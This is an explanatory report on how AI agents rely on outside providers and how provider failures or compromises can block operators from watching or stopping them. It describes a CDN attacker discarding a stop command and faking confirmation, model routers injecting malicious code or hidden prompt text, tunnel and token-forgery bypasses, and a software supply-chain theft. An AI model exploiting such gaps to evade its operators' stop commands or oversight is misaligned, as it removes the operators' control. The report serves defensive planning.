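# How AI agents depend on infrastructure run by others, and what that means for stopping and overseeing them

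## What does an AI agent rely on that its operator does not run?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools and services, with little or no human approval of each step. A system that checks the cupboard for printer paper, picks a supplier and places the order is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only drafts the order is not. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides an agent's core loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses to continue.

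The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the agent and answers for what it does. The operator needs to own very little of what the agent uses. The model usually runs on an AI company's machines, the traffic crosses other companies' networks, and another company may confirm the agent's identity when it logs in somewhere. Each of these companies is a provider, meaning an outside company whose service the agent or its operator relies on. Operators often watch and stop their agents through the same providers, so a fault at one of them can disrupt the agent, the means of stopping it, or both.

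Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call using a model through a vendor's service the default way to deploy a capable agent, because the operator avoids the cost of running a model and gets immediate access to the strongest ones. They add that criminals use the same services for the same reasons. An agent can also rely on outside parties other than the model vendor. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a compliance application in which two agents use an outside company's model, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations, all on rented cloud machines. They write that the components that govern an agent's behaviour are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party".

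### The parts

An identity provider is a service that checks who a person or program is and issues tokens that other services accept. For example, when someone signs in to a newspaper's site with a Google account, Google checks the password and sends the newspaper the result, which the newspaper accepts without seeing the check itself. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, calls Google's message an assertion and the newspaper the relying party. According to NIST, the identity provider creates the assertion only after a person with an existing account has proved to it who they are.

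A token is a digital pass that lets its holder use a service until it expires or someone revokes it, much as a hotel key card opens a room until checkout for whoever carries it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, notes that agents use secret keys or tokens to prove who they are to services and to one another. NIST, however, wrote its definitions for people and limits the "subject" of an identity check to a natural person. A separate project on the identity of software agents, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still collecting comments in mid-2026.

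Cloud IAM (identity and access management) is a cloud company's system for deciding what each identity may do. In an office building with electronic locks, the identity provider would issue the badge that shows who somebody is, and cloud IAM would keep the separate list of doors that badge opens.

A tunnel is a connection opened from inside a private network to an outside relay, through which outside services can reach in. Many home security cameras work like this. The camera connects to its maker's servers and keeps the connection open, and the owner's phone reaches the camera through it, so the home network doesn't have to accept connections from the whole internet.

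A content delivery network (CDN) is a company's worldwide set of servers that stand between users and a site. These servers often filter traffic and check logins too. A reader in Lisbon who opens a Canadian newspaper probably gets the page from a machine in or near Lisbon. The CDN often also provides the box that asks visitors to show they are human.

The control plane is the part of a service that people use to change settings, permissions and deployments. The data plane is the part that does the service's ongoing work. In an office lock system, the screen where an administrator adds and removes badges is the control plane, and the lock that reads badges at the door is the data plane. If the screen freezes, the doors still open for every badge already on the list, including the badge of someone dismissed an hour ago.

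*Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two parts of a cloud service. To launch a rented server, the control plane has to find a machine with room, allocate a network connection, prepare storage, generate credentials and add security rules. Once the server is running, it belongs to the data plane. AWS builds data planes with fewer moving parts than control planes, and infers that they are statistically less likely to fail. This is the company's account of its own design, and it rests more on an argument from complexity than on a count of failures. If AWS is right, an agent may keep running when the system needed to stop it has failed, because the agent's work runs mostly on data planes, while withdrawing its permission is a change of settings that goes through a control plane.

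### A purchasing agent and its six providers

The example from here on is an invented firm that makes pumps. Its purchasing agent keeps parts in stock and makes 20 tool calls a minute. An AI lab hosts both the model and the agent loop. The agent reaches the firm's private tools, such as its stock database, through a tunnel run by a network company. Staff and the agent both get their tokens from an outside identity provider, and the agent's permissions are stored in the IAM system of the cloud company that rents the firm its servers. Managers control the agent from an admin console, a web page behind a CDN, and receive alerts through the office suite that also holds their email and chat. The firm therefore relies on six outside companies to run and oversee the agent, or five if it buys the tunnel and the CDN from the same company, as some firms do.

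AI labs began offering to host an agent's whole loop fairly recently. Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026) announced one such service, Claude Managed Agents, on 8 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the customer chooses the model, the instructions and the tools, and Anthropic supplies the loop and the machinery around it. Sessions can last for hours or start on a schedule with nobody present. Customers can run the sandbox, the enclosed space where the agent runs commands, on their own machines, but the conversation history stays on Anthropic's servers.

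An example purchase begins when a scheduled session starts at the lab and the model reads its standing instruction to keep shaft seals in stock. The identity provider checks the agent's credentials and issues a token. The lab then sends a request through the tunnel into the firm's private network to read the stock database, and the reply that 12 seals are left comes back the same way. The agent compares prices, chooses a supplier and calls the ordering tool, which runs in the firm's account at the cloud company. Cloud IAM confirms that this identity may place the order before it goes to the supplier. The loop then records the result, and a notice appears in the buyers' chat channel. The purchase takes perhaps five tool calls and fifteen seconds.

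A command to stop the agent takes a different route. A kill switch is any means by which a human can halt an agent or take away its power to act. The firm has several. It can interrupt the session at the lab, disable the agent's account at the identity provider, remove its permissions in cloud IAM, or cut the tunnel. Each has a stop path, which is everything that must work for the stop command to take effect, from the alert to the last service that must refuse the agent.

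Suppose the agent misreads a unit and starts to order seals by the crate. A rule in the firm's cloud account flags the spending, and the duty manager gets an alert in the office suite. She opens the admin console. Her browser connects through the CDN to the console, which runs at the cloud company and sends her to the identity provider to sign in. She presses stop, and the console sends an interrupt to the lab. If she is careful, she also uses cloud IAM to revoke the agent's permission to place orders, so that the ordering tool will refuse the agent whatever happens at the lab. If she presses stop five minutes after the alert, the agent will have made another 100 tool calls in that time.

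| Provider | In the purchase | In the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Runs the model and the loop | Receives and applies the interrupt |
| Identity provider | Issues the agent's token | Signs the manager in |
| Cloud company | Checks the agent's permission, runs the ordering tool | Raises the alert, runs the console, withdraws the permission |
| Network company | Carries the tool calls through the tunnel | No part, unless the manager cuts the tunnel |
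| CDN | No part | Delivers the admin console |
| Office suite | Carries a notice afterwards; the order does not depend on it | Delivers the alert |

The purchase depends on four providers and the stop depends on five. The exact counts would differ at another firm and matter less than the bottom two rows. The agent can go on buying while the CDN or the office suite is down, and the manager may then have no alert, or no console to open. The reverse can also happen, because a failed tunnel leaves the agent with no private tools to call.

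When a provider fails, an AI agent may keep spending money and changing records while its operator can neither see what it is doing nor stop it. If the same failure happens behind an ordinary website, visitors get an error page and little else happens until the service returns.

A stop command can take time to work even after it reaches the lab. In Anthropic's service, an interrupt is a message that joins a queue. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the sender gets an acknowledgment once the message is queued, before the agent applies it. A model response in progress then stops at once, but the interrupt can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. When the session goes idle, it reports the same stop reason as a session that finished its turn. A manager who sees "idle" on the console therefore knows that the agent's turn is over, but cannot tell from that alone whether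 her command ended it.

Some operators put the stop button in the chat window, where people already are. Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* explains that when a user of the workplace chat service clicks the button, Slack sends a notice to the software that runs the agent, and that software has to do the stopping. If its developers never signed up for the notice, the user sees a loading indicator that does not respond to clicks. With a button like this, the pump firm would rely on its office suite twice to stop the agent, once to deliver the alert and once to send the command.

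### Three kinds of trust

A firm can trust a provider in three separate ways. It may count on the service to be available when needed (availability), count on the provider to carry data unaltered and unread (faithful carriage), or let the provider decide who is allowed to act (authority). A provider can deserve one kind of trust without the others. For example, a firm relies on a courier to arrive and to leave a sealed envelope unopened, but the courier doesn't decide who may sign the contract inside.

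Security engineers traditionally ask about confidentiality, integrity and availability. Dehghantanha applies all three to agents: an attacker may leak what the agent knows, alter what it does, or crash it and run up its bills. Confidentiality and integrity together make up faithful carriage. Authority needs a separate category, and Dehghantanha in effect provides one by counting the issuing of credentials as part of the "trusted computing base", the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. That base includes whatever issues the agent's tokens but not a web search tool.

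The three are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. Encryption can remove most of the need to trust a carrier with the content of messages, but it does nothing to keep the carrier running. The system that Bodea and colleagues built takes this protection further. It uses processors and graphics chips that shield their memory from the cloud company's own software, so an agent's data stays private and intact even if an attacker controls the cloud infrastructure. The system explicitly does not protect against denial of service, so a cloud company that cannot read the agent's memory can still switch the machine off. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* makes the same division for a tunnel that the network company Cloudflare carries. It does not promise that the tunnel will be available, but encryption keeps Cloudflare from reading the content, and each tool separately checks who may use it.

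The three kinds of failure also look different to the operator. Lost availability usually produces error messages. Someone who reads the traffic leaves no trace in it. Misused authority is worse still, because the records look right. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical purchasing agent, similar to the pump firm's, whose owner gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under an identity the firm trusted. The example doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but each step in it follows from ordinary choices about access.

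The pump firm needs its network company to be available, and has to trust it for carriage only to the extent that the firm leaves the content of its messages open to it. The CDN must deliver the console, and if it also filters traffic or checks logins, it reads that traffic and partly controls who gets in. The office suite must deliver alerts promptly and unchanged. The identity provider has authority over both the staff and the agent. The firm has to place all three kinds of trust in the cloud company and in the lab. The lab's model also picks the agent's next action, but whether it picks well is a separate question from whether the lab's service can be relied on.

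### Why operators miss these dependencies

If somebody asked the pump firm for its providers, it would probably name the six in the table. The real list is longer, because every provider has providers. OpenAI (2026) publishes the companies that process its customers' data, and for its API, the service through which other firms' software calls its models, the list of July 2026 includes Cloudflare as CDN, six companies for cloud infrastructure, and Okta, an identity company, for user authentication. Had the pump firm chosen OpenAI as its lab and Okta for its own logins, it would depend on Okta twice, and only once by choice. (OpenAI uses Okta's Auth0 service, a different product from the one that usually signs in a firm's staff, so a fault in one need not reach the other. The firm would still have to find that out.)

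Cloudflare (2025) in turn names Google as a supplier for its Zero Trust service, which customers use to control who may reach their private systems. It also names Slack, Zendesk and Salesforce for customer support, so a customer who needs to reach a person at Cloudflare in an emergency may depend on those three companies. OpenAI and Cloudflare also name each other as suppliers. Cloudflare lists OpenAI for a product that passes customers' requests to AI models.

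Inherited dependencies also change without any action by the customer. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a supplier for parts of its Copilot assistant as of June 2026. Some requests that went to Microsoft's own machines by default can now go to machines that OpenAI operates. An office that listed its suppliers in May would have had an outdated list by July.

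Operators can also overlook a dependency because the agent and its controls share it. Engineers tend to list the identity provider twice, once for how the agent logs in and once for how managers log in, and each entry looks fine on its own. The same can happen with monitoring. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer in which an operator can see each tool an agent has used, with counts of calls and failures, and jump to any single call in the transcript. The viewer is useful, but Anthropic provides it and also runs the agent. If Anthropic's systems have problems, the operator may lose both the view of the agent and control over it.

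No single party sees everything an agent does, whoever runs the loop. Chocron and colleagues point out that when the operator runs it, the model vendor sees only the calls to its model and none of the agent's actions in the outside world. A lab that hosts the loop also sees the tool calls, but it does not automatically see what a tool does next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an operator's monitoring may not cover the tools, that agents can act faster than the people watching them can follow, and that compromised third-party components can be very hard to detect.

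Documents seldom show everything an agent relies on. A contract names the company that signed it, and a system diagram usually shows what the firm's own engineers built. The suppliers' lists come closest, but companies publish them to tell customers who handles their data, not whose failure would stop the service. Cloudflare's list therefore includes both Slack and Google without showing whether the service would stop if either failed. A company that handles no customer data, such as the one that issues a website's security certificates, need not appear. The Australian guidance recommends a registry of outside components and a "software bill of materials", an inventory of the parts inside a program. This can record the code in the pump firm's ordering tool, but it will not normally show that the manager's sign-in and the agent's token come from the same company.

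## Who can read, alter or cut the connection between an agent and its tools?

When the pump firm's agent checks how many shaft seals are left, the request goes from the lab to a database inside the firm's private network. The firm's firewall blocks incoming connections from the internet but, like most firewalls, allows outgoing ones. A program inside the network has already used an outgoing connection to open a tunnel, and the request comes in through it.

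Every company along the route can cut the connection. Whether it can also read or change the messages depends on where the encryption begins and ends.

### Anthropic's tunnel, step by step

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard by which agents call outside tools and data sources. A program that offers tools in this way, such as the one in front of the firm's stock database, is an MCP server. Anthropic's MCP tunnels let its model Claude reach MCP servers that have no public address. In its guide for administrators, Anthropic describes two components that the customer runs inside its own network. One is Cloudflare's open-source connector, cloudflared. The other is Anthropic's proxy, which decrypts each request and passes it to the right server. If the pump firm used this product, a stock check would go like this:

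1. The connector opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare's network and holds it open.
2. Anthropic's servers encrypt the agent's request for the firm's proxy and send it to the web address that Anthropic assigned to the tunnel.
3. Cloudflare carries the encrypted request along the open connection to the connector, which hands it to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that its destination is in an allowed range of private addresses, and forwards it to the stock server.
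5. The stock server checks the login token that came with the request and answers along the same path.

TLS, the encryption that protects https websites, covers the request from Anthropic's servers to the proxy, so Cloudflare cannot read it. A second, outer layer encrypts the connection between Anthropic and Cloudflare, where each side also proves its identity to the other. Between the proxy and the stock server, the request is encrypted only if the firm arranges it, and the sample address in Anthropic's guide uses unencrypted http. Anthropic reads everything because it hosts the agent's loop.

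According to Anthropic, Cloudflare can still see the internet address and a fingerprint of the machine that runs the connector, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of the traffic. From this data, Cloudflare could probably tell when the purchasing agent is busy, but not what it buys. Encryption prevents Cloudflare from reading the content, while Anthropic's contract with Cloudflare restricts what it may do with the data it can see.

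Two secrets protect the firm's end. The tunnel token lets a connector attach to the tunnel, and a TLS private key proves that the proxy is the firm's. Anthropic warns that an attacker with both could impersonate the proxy and read the requests, including the tokens that the agent presents to its tools. The attacker could presumably also send false replies, for example that the firm has run out of seals.

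An administrator's login may give an attacker as much access as both secrets together. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, customers manage tunnels through an interface that can reveal the tunnel token and register a new certificate authority, the key that vouches for the proxy's certificate. Someone with full access to that interface could register their own key instead of stealing the old one. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends single sign-on for these administrators, so that the customer's identity provider controls their sessions. The tunnel's privacy then depends partly on the identity provider, even though that company carries none of the tunnel's traffic.

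Neither Anthropic nor Cloudflare commits to keeping the tunnel available. The firm can run copies of the two components on several machines in case one breaks, but every copy still connects through Cloudflare.

The firm can also cut the tunnel deliberately, without help from either company, by stopping the two components with a command on its own machine. By default, the proxy gives requests already under way up to 30 seconds to finish, but Anthropic's emergency instructions for one common setup skip the wait. The next steps are to detach the tool servers from the agent's sessions and to archive the tunnel, which invalidates its token. Cutting the tunnel stops the pump firm's stock checks at once, but it stops the orders only if the ordering tool is also behind the tunnel.

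Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced the product in May 2026 as a research preview for which customers had to request access, and this was still its status in late November 2026. Anthropic can still change or discontinue it at any time. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* promises developers at least one week's notice of changes that would break an existing setup. A firm that counts on cutting the tunnel as a kill switch should therefore check after each update that it still works.

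### OpenAI's tunnel

OpenAI's product has a similar name and purpose but uses no outside tunnel company. In *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, Kurylenko (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that such a company would be one more vendor for the customer to review, sign a contract with and trust, and one more party that sees the metadata. The argument favours OpenAI's own product, but each extra company on the route does add a dependency.

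OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a small open-source client that the customer runs near its tool server. The client connects out to OpenAI over HTTPS, collects any request waiting in OpenAI's queue, forwards it to the tool server and posts the answer back. The encryption runs between the client and OpenAI, so OpenAI reads the messages it carries. It would read them anyway, because its model writes the requests and processes the answers.

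A firm that picks this tunnel to avoid Cloudflare should first ask OpenAI whether Cloudflare can read the tunnel's traffic. OpenAI's supplier list of July 2026 included Cloudflare as the CDN for its API, and according to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026), the client connects to the API's ordinary address by default. If Cloudflare's servers stand in front of that address and decrypt the traffic, Cloudflare could read more of what passes through this tunnel than through Anthropic's.

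In August 2026 OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* listed no limits. By November it listed a default limit of 600 requests a minute, thirty times the pace of the pump firm's agent, and a deadline of 120 seconds from when a request joins the queue to the final reply. OpenAI calls these limits "service protections, not throughput or latency guarantees". A firm that cuts the tunnel by shutting down the client should leave the client off for longer than the 120-second deadline, in case the queue still holds a request from before the stop.

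### Relaying and decrypting

In Anthropic's tunnel, Cloudflare relays only encrypted data that it has no key to read. An attacker who took over such a relay could delay or drop the agent's requests and record when they pass. If the attacker changed the encrypted data, the TLS integrity check would fail at the receiving end and the connection would break.

When a website uses a CDN, by contrast, the visitor's encrypted connection usually ends at the CDN's server, which reads the request, filters it and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The browser shows nothing unusual, but the CDN can read everything that passes between the visitor and the website. It needs this access to filter and store pages.

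The pump firm's admin console is behind a CDN of this kind. An attacker in control of the CDN could copy the duty manager's login token as she signs in. The attacker could also discard her command to stop the agent and send her browser a false confirmation that it had stopped. She would have to check somewhere else, such as the supplier's order confirmations, to discover that the agent was still buying.

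| Party in the middle | What it can read | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare in Anthropic's tunnel | Addresses, timing and volume | Delay or cut the agent's tool calls |
| OpenAI's tunnel service | Every tool call and reply | Delay, cut, read or alter them |
| A CDN that decrypts, in front of the console | Pages, commands and login tokens | Delay, cut, read or alter them, including a stop command |

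Cloudflare sells both kinds of service, so a firm cannot tell which kind it has just by seeing Cloudflare on a supplier list. The firm needs to know where each encrypted connection ends and who holds the key there.

### When an outside request looks local

A proxy or tunnel can also defeat a security check while working correctly. Much software treats requests from its own machine or network as safe, and a proxy can make an outside request look like one of these.

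OpenClaw is agent software that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It had two flaws of this sort in early 2026. The first, CVE-2026-29613, was in BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. According to OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), the plugin did not check the password on messages from the "loopback" address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. That was reasonable as long as only programs on the same computer could use the address. But when an owner put a proxy such as Cloudflare Tunnel or Tailscale in front of OpenClaw, the proxy typically passed messages from the internet on over loopback. Anyone who could reach the proxy could therefore send the agent messages without the password. An agent may act on a message as an instruction, so the harm depended on which tools the owner had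 given it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-32045, involved Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices into a private network. Tailscale's proxy can add a line of text, called a header, to each request to name the user, and OpenClaw can accept this header instead of a password. The developers meant this to work only for the live connection behind OpenClaw's control page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) explains that in the affected versions it also worked for ordinary web requests to OpenClaw, so someone on the trusted network could make those requests without a password.

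| | CVE-2026-29613 | CVE-2026-32045 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenClaw accepted as proof | A connection from the same computer | A header from Tailscale that names the user |
| Who was exposed | Owners who had enabled BlueBubbles and put it behind a proxy | Owners who had enabled login by Tailscale header |
| Affected versions | All before 2026.2.12 | All before 2026.2.21 |
| Severity out of 10 | 5.9 (medium) or 8.2 (high) | 5.9 or 6.9 (medium), or 8.2 (high) |
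| Fix | Version 2026.2.12 always requires the password | Version 2026.2.21 limits header login to the control page |

The two scores for the first flaw differ because they come from successive versions of the same scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) gives a third score, 7.5, based on an assessment that NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the official US record, shows as replaced on 6 March. The new assessment treats the flaw as tampering rather than an information leak, which fits a flaw that lets outsiders insert messages. The scores for the second flaw differ because the assessors disagree about the damage. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) reproduces, gives 6.9 for limited tampering. The security firm VulnCheck, whose score appears in NVD's *CVE-2026-32045 Detail* (2026), gives 8.2 for a serious leak.

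Counting advisories would overstate how often this happened, because GitLab's *CVE-2026-26316* (2026) appears to describe the first flaw under another number. Both entries link to the same code change.

OpenClaw now warns owners about the general problem in its *Gateway exposure runbook*. There, "the proxy becomes the authentication boundary", so it has to do the checking that the software behind it no longer can. The proxy must check who users are before forwarding anything, and remove any identity headers that visitors add themselves. The firewall must block every route around the proxy. After each change, the owner should confirm that an unauthorised visitor is turned away.

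The pump firm could make the same mistake with its stock server. The server may never have needed a password while only staff in the building could reach it. Once the firm installs a tunnel, requests that start at the lab reach the server from a proxy inside the network. Anthropic's tunnel does not log in to the tool servers, and Anthropic tells customers to make each server require its own login.

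### Model routers

In addition to the tunnel between an agent and its tools, some operators put a company's router between the agent and its model. The agent sends its request to the router, which picks one of the accounts it holds with model companies, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and returns the answer (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). Developers use routers to reach several models through one address, to save money, and to switch models when one is unavailable, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

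The router decrypts everything, so it can read each prompt and alter each answer. Altered answers are more dangerous for an agent than for a person reading a chatbot's reply, because the agent acts on them. If the model's answer contains a harmless command and the router substitutes another, the agent runs the substitute with whatever access it has and cannot tell that the command was changed. The lab's safety training does not protect against this, because the router changes the answer after the model has produced it.

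A router also weakens the operator's oversight. If the pump firm ran its own agent loop and bought model access from a router, its logs would record the altered command as the model's output, and its engineers would probably blame the model. They could not compare the logs with the lab's records, because the account at the lab would belong to the router. The firm also could not ask the lab to cut off its agent, because the lab would see only the router's account, which might carry many other customers' traffic.

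Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from the online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops built on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

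These rates are for cheap and free routers, not for the service a firm gets under contract with an established company. Even among cheap and free routers, the count of nine may be too low. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions, and a test that never met those conditions would have missed them.

Liu and colleagues also found that an honest router can expose its customers. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, set up poorly secured decoy routers, and monitored the traffic. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) of model use, and 99 credentials passed through them across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that doesn't ask a human for approval. A router may buy its own access from another, less careful router, and the customer chooses only the first one in the chain.

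*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found less wrongdoing. It tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 answers. But it used harmless, one-off requests, which might not have triggered an attack that starts only when credentials appear or a session runs long. The sample was also small. If 2% of routers were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The two studies also covered different markets, since Wu and colleagues chose services that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal.

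Their other results matter more for control. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. None did so when the researchers tested again 11 to 18 days later, which suggests that one inspection is a poor guide to a router's behavior over the following month. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These routers may have reported false counts or added text to the prompt. If they added text, the model receives instructions that the operator did not write and cannot see.

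An operator can partly protect itself. Liu and colleagues tested three defences on the customer's side: a log that nobody can rewrite, a filter that looks for unusual answers, and a gate that checks each tool call against a list of rules and refuses the call if it cannot make the check. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, citing the full paper, reports that the filter caught 89% of plain insertions but only about half of those designed to evade it.

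A more complete remedy would be for the model company to sign each answer, so the agent could detect any change made in transit. The same post reports that Liu and colleagues found no major company doing this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes sealing the router inside protected hardware, much as Bodea and colleagues do for agents, so that the router's operator cannot read the traffic.

### The LiteLLM compromise

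A firm can avoid outside routers by running the same kind of software itself, such as the popular open-source program LiteLLM. The firm's requests then pass through its own machine, but it still has to trust the program's publisher, and that trust failed in March 2026.

On 24 March someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a publishing token exposed through a compromised Trivy dependency. The token let its holder release software in LiteLLM's name, and computers that fetched the newest version installed it like any other update. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive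 Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, with discovering the attack.

The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machines they ran on and sent them to an outside address. Such a theft is especially harmful at a gateway, because the gateway normally holds the keys for every model company the firm uses. One bad update could therefore expose accounts at several providers the firm thought were independent.

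The accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM's statement, last updated while its investigation was still open, gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's later report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The longer period fits that count better. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced about 68,000 installs of all versions combined. InfoQ's early count of more than 40,000 downloads is also well below PyPI's. None of these figures is a count of victims, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

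Whether a firm was hit depended largely on how it installed updates. Users of LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because that image fixes the exact version of each component. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs took the newest version. Some firms may have installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it as a component.

PyPI recommends waiting for a period, such as three days, before installing new releases. That would have been enough in March, but waiting also delays urgent repairs unless the firm exempts them. LiteLLM has needed such repairs since. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, in an update of 1 October, covers eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, including one for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its keys for the model companies.

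## Who could impersonate an agent or grant it powers its operator never gave?

When the pump firm's agent orders shaft seals, the ordering tool receives a request with a token and places the order if the token is valid. The tool cannot inspect the agent, so anyone who can produce a valid token can order seals as the agent. Anyone who can edit the agent's permissions can also give it new powers without changing its model or instructions.

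### How an agent gets its authority

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client program, much like a phone app that fetches a bank balance. Such programs commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another service without knowing anyone's password. An order for seals takes five steps:

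1. The agent's software proves to the identity provider that it is the purchasing agent.
2. The identity provider writes a token that names the agent, the service it may use and the time the token expires. It then signs the token with a private key.
3. The agent sends the token to the ordering tool along with the order.
4. The tool checks the signature with the identity provider's public key, and checks that the token is meant for this tool and has not expired.
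5. Cloud IAM looks up what the named identity may do, and allows or refuses the order.

Only the private key can produce a token's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The tool can check a token without contacting the identity provider, so it will also accept a correctly signed token that the identity provider never issued. Someone who steals the private key can forge tokens for both the purchasing agent and the duty manager.

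An administrator of the identity provider or of cloud IAM can create a new identity or add permissions to an existing one. The systems will then issue and accept real tokens for it, so the administrator doesn't need to forge any. A thief who has neither the key to forge tokens nor an administrator's role can still copy a token the agent already holds.

South recommends that developers leave login decisions to a dedicated identity provider instead of writing their own checks for each tool. This gives a firm one place to set and withdraw an agent's access, but a mistake by the provider can affect every tool that relies on it. (WorkOS, which sells such login services, supported the paper with the author's time.) The identity provider also doesn't cover every login. An MCP server often has to log in to another service, and South found no full standard for that step, so developers often build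 their own method.

### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign their own tokens, which let them read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes the intruders as a group affiliated with China.

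Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing keys of this type by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open organisations' mailboxes too. Together, these failures let the intruders into essentially any account in Microsoft's hosted email service.

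The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team saw unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June, and the next day a rule the team had written raised several alerts. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and realised only on 26 June that someone was signing tokens with its key. Most of the other victims could not have found out by themselves, because only Microsoft had the information to identify them.

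Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but later found it had no evidence for it and corrected it six months after publication. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had got the key. It had replaced the key and fixed the flaw, but it could not show its customers that it had blocked the way the intruders got the key.

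### Tokens accepted for the wrong customer

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, and each customer has its own separate part of it, called a tenant. In July 2025 a security researcher found that an old interface to Entra ID accepted certain internal Microsoft tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's own account, concludes that the flaw could have given an attacker full control of every tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

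Customers could not have prevented this, because their security policies did not apply to these tokens. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them earlier. Microsoft kept no log of issuing them, and an attacker could have read a customer's directory through the old interface without leaving a trace. Changes usually left a record, but it would have attributed them to one of the customer's real administrators, with the name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange, in place of the administrator's own. Only someone who knew to look for that mismatch would have detected the attacker.

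The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data. Customers can search their own logs for suspicious changes, but they have to rely on Microsoft's account of whether anyone read their data.

### Real tokens in the wrong hands

Salesloft, a sales software company, sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Many firms had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, and Drift held tokens for those connections. Thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export those records from 8 to 18 August 2025, and possibly for longer, according to Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

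Salesforce's own software had no flaw, and the tokens were real, but Salesloft had failed to keep them safe. The thieves then searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, so a firm that had given Drift access only to its sales data could also have lost control of its cloud account. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later Google found that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. In its account, Google doesn't explain who first noticed the thefts, or how. In late October 2025, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers did much the same through Gainsight, another program that firms connect to Salesforce.

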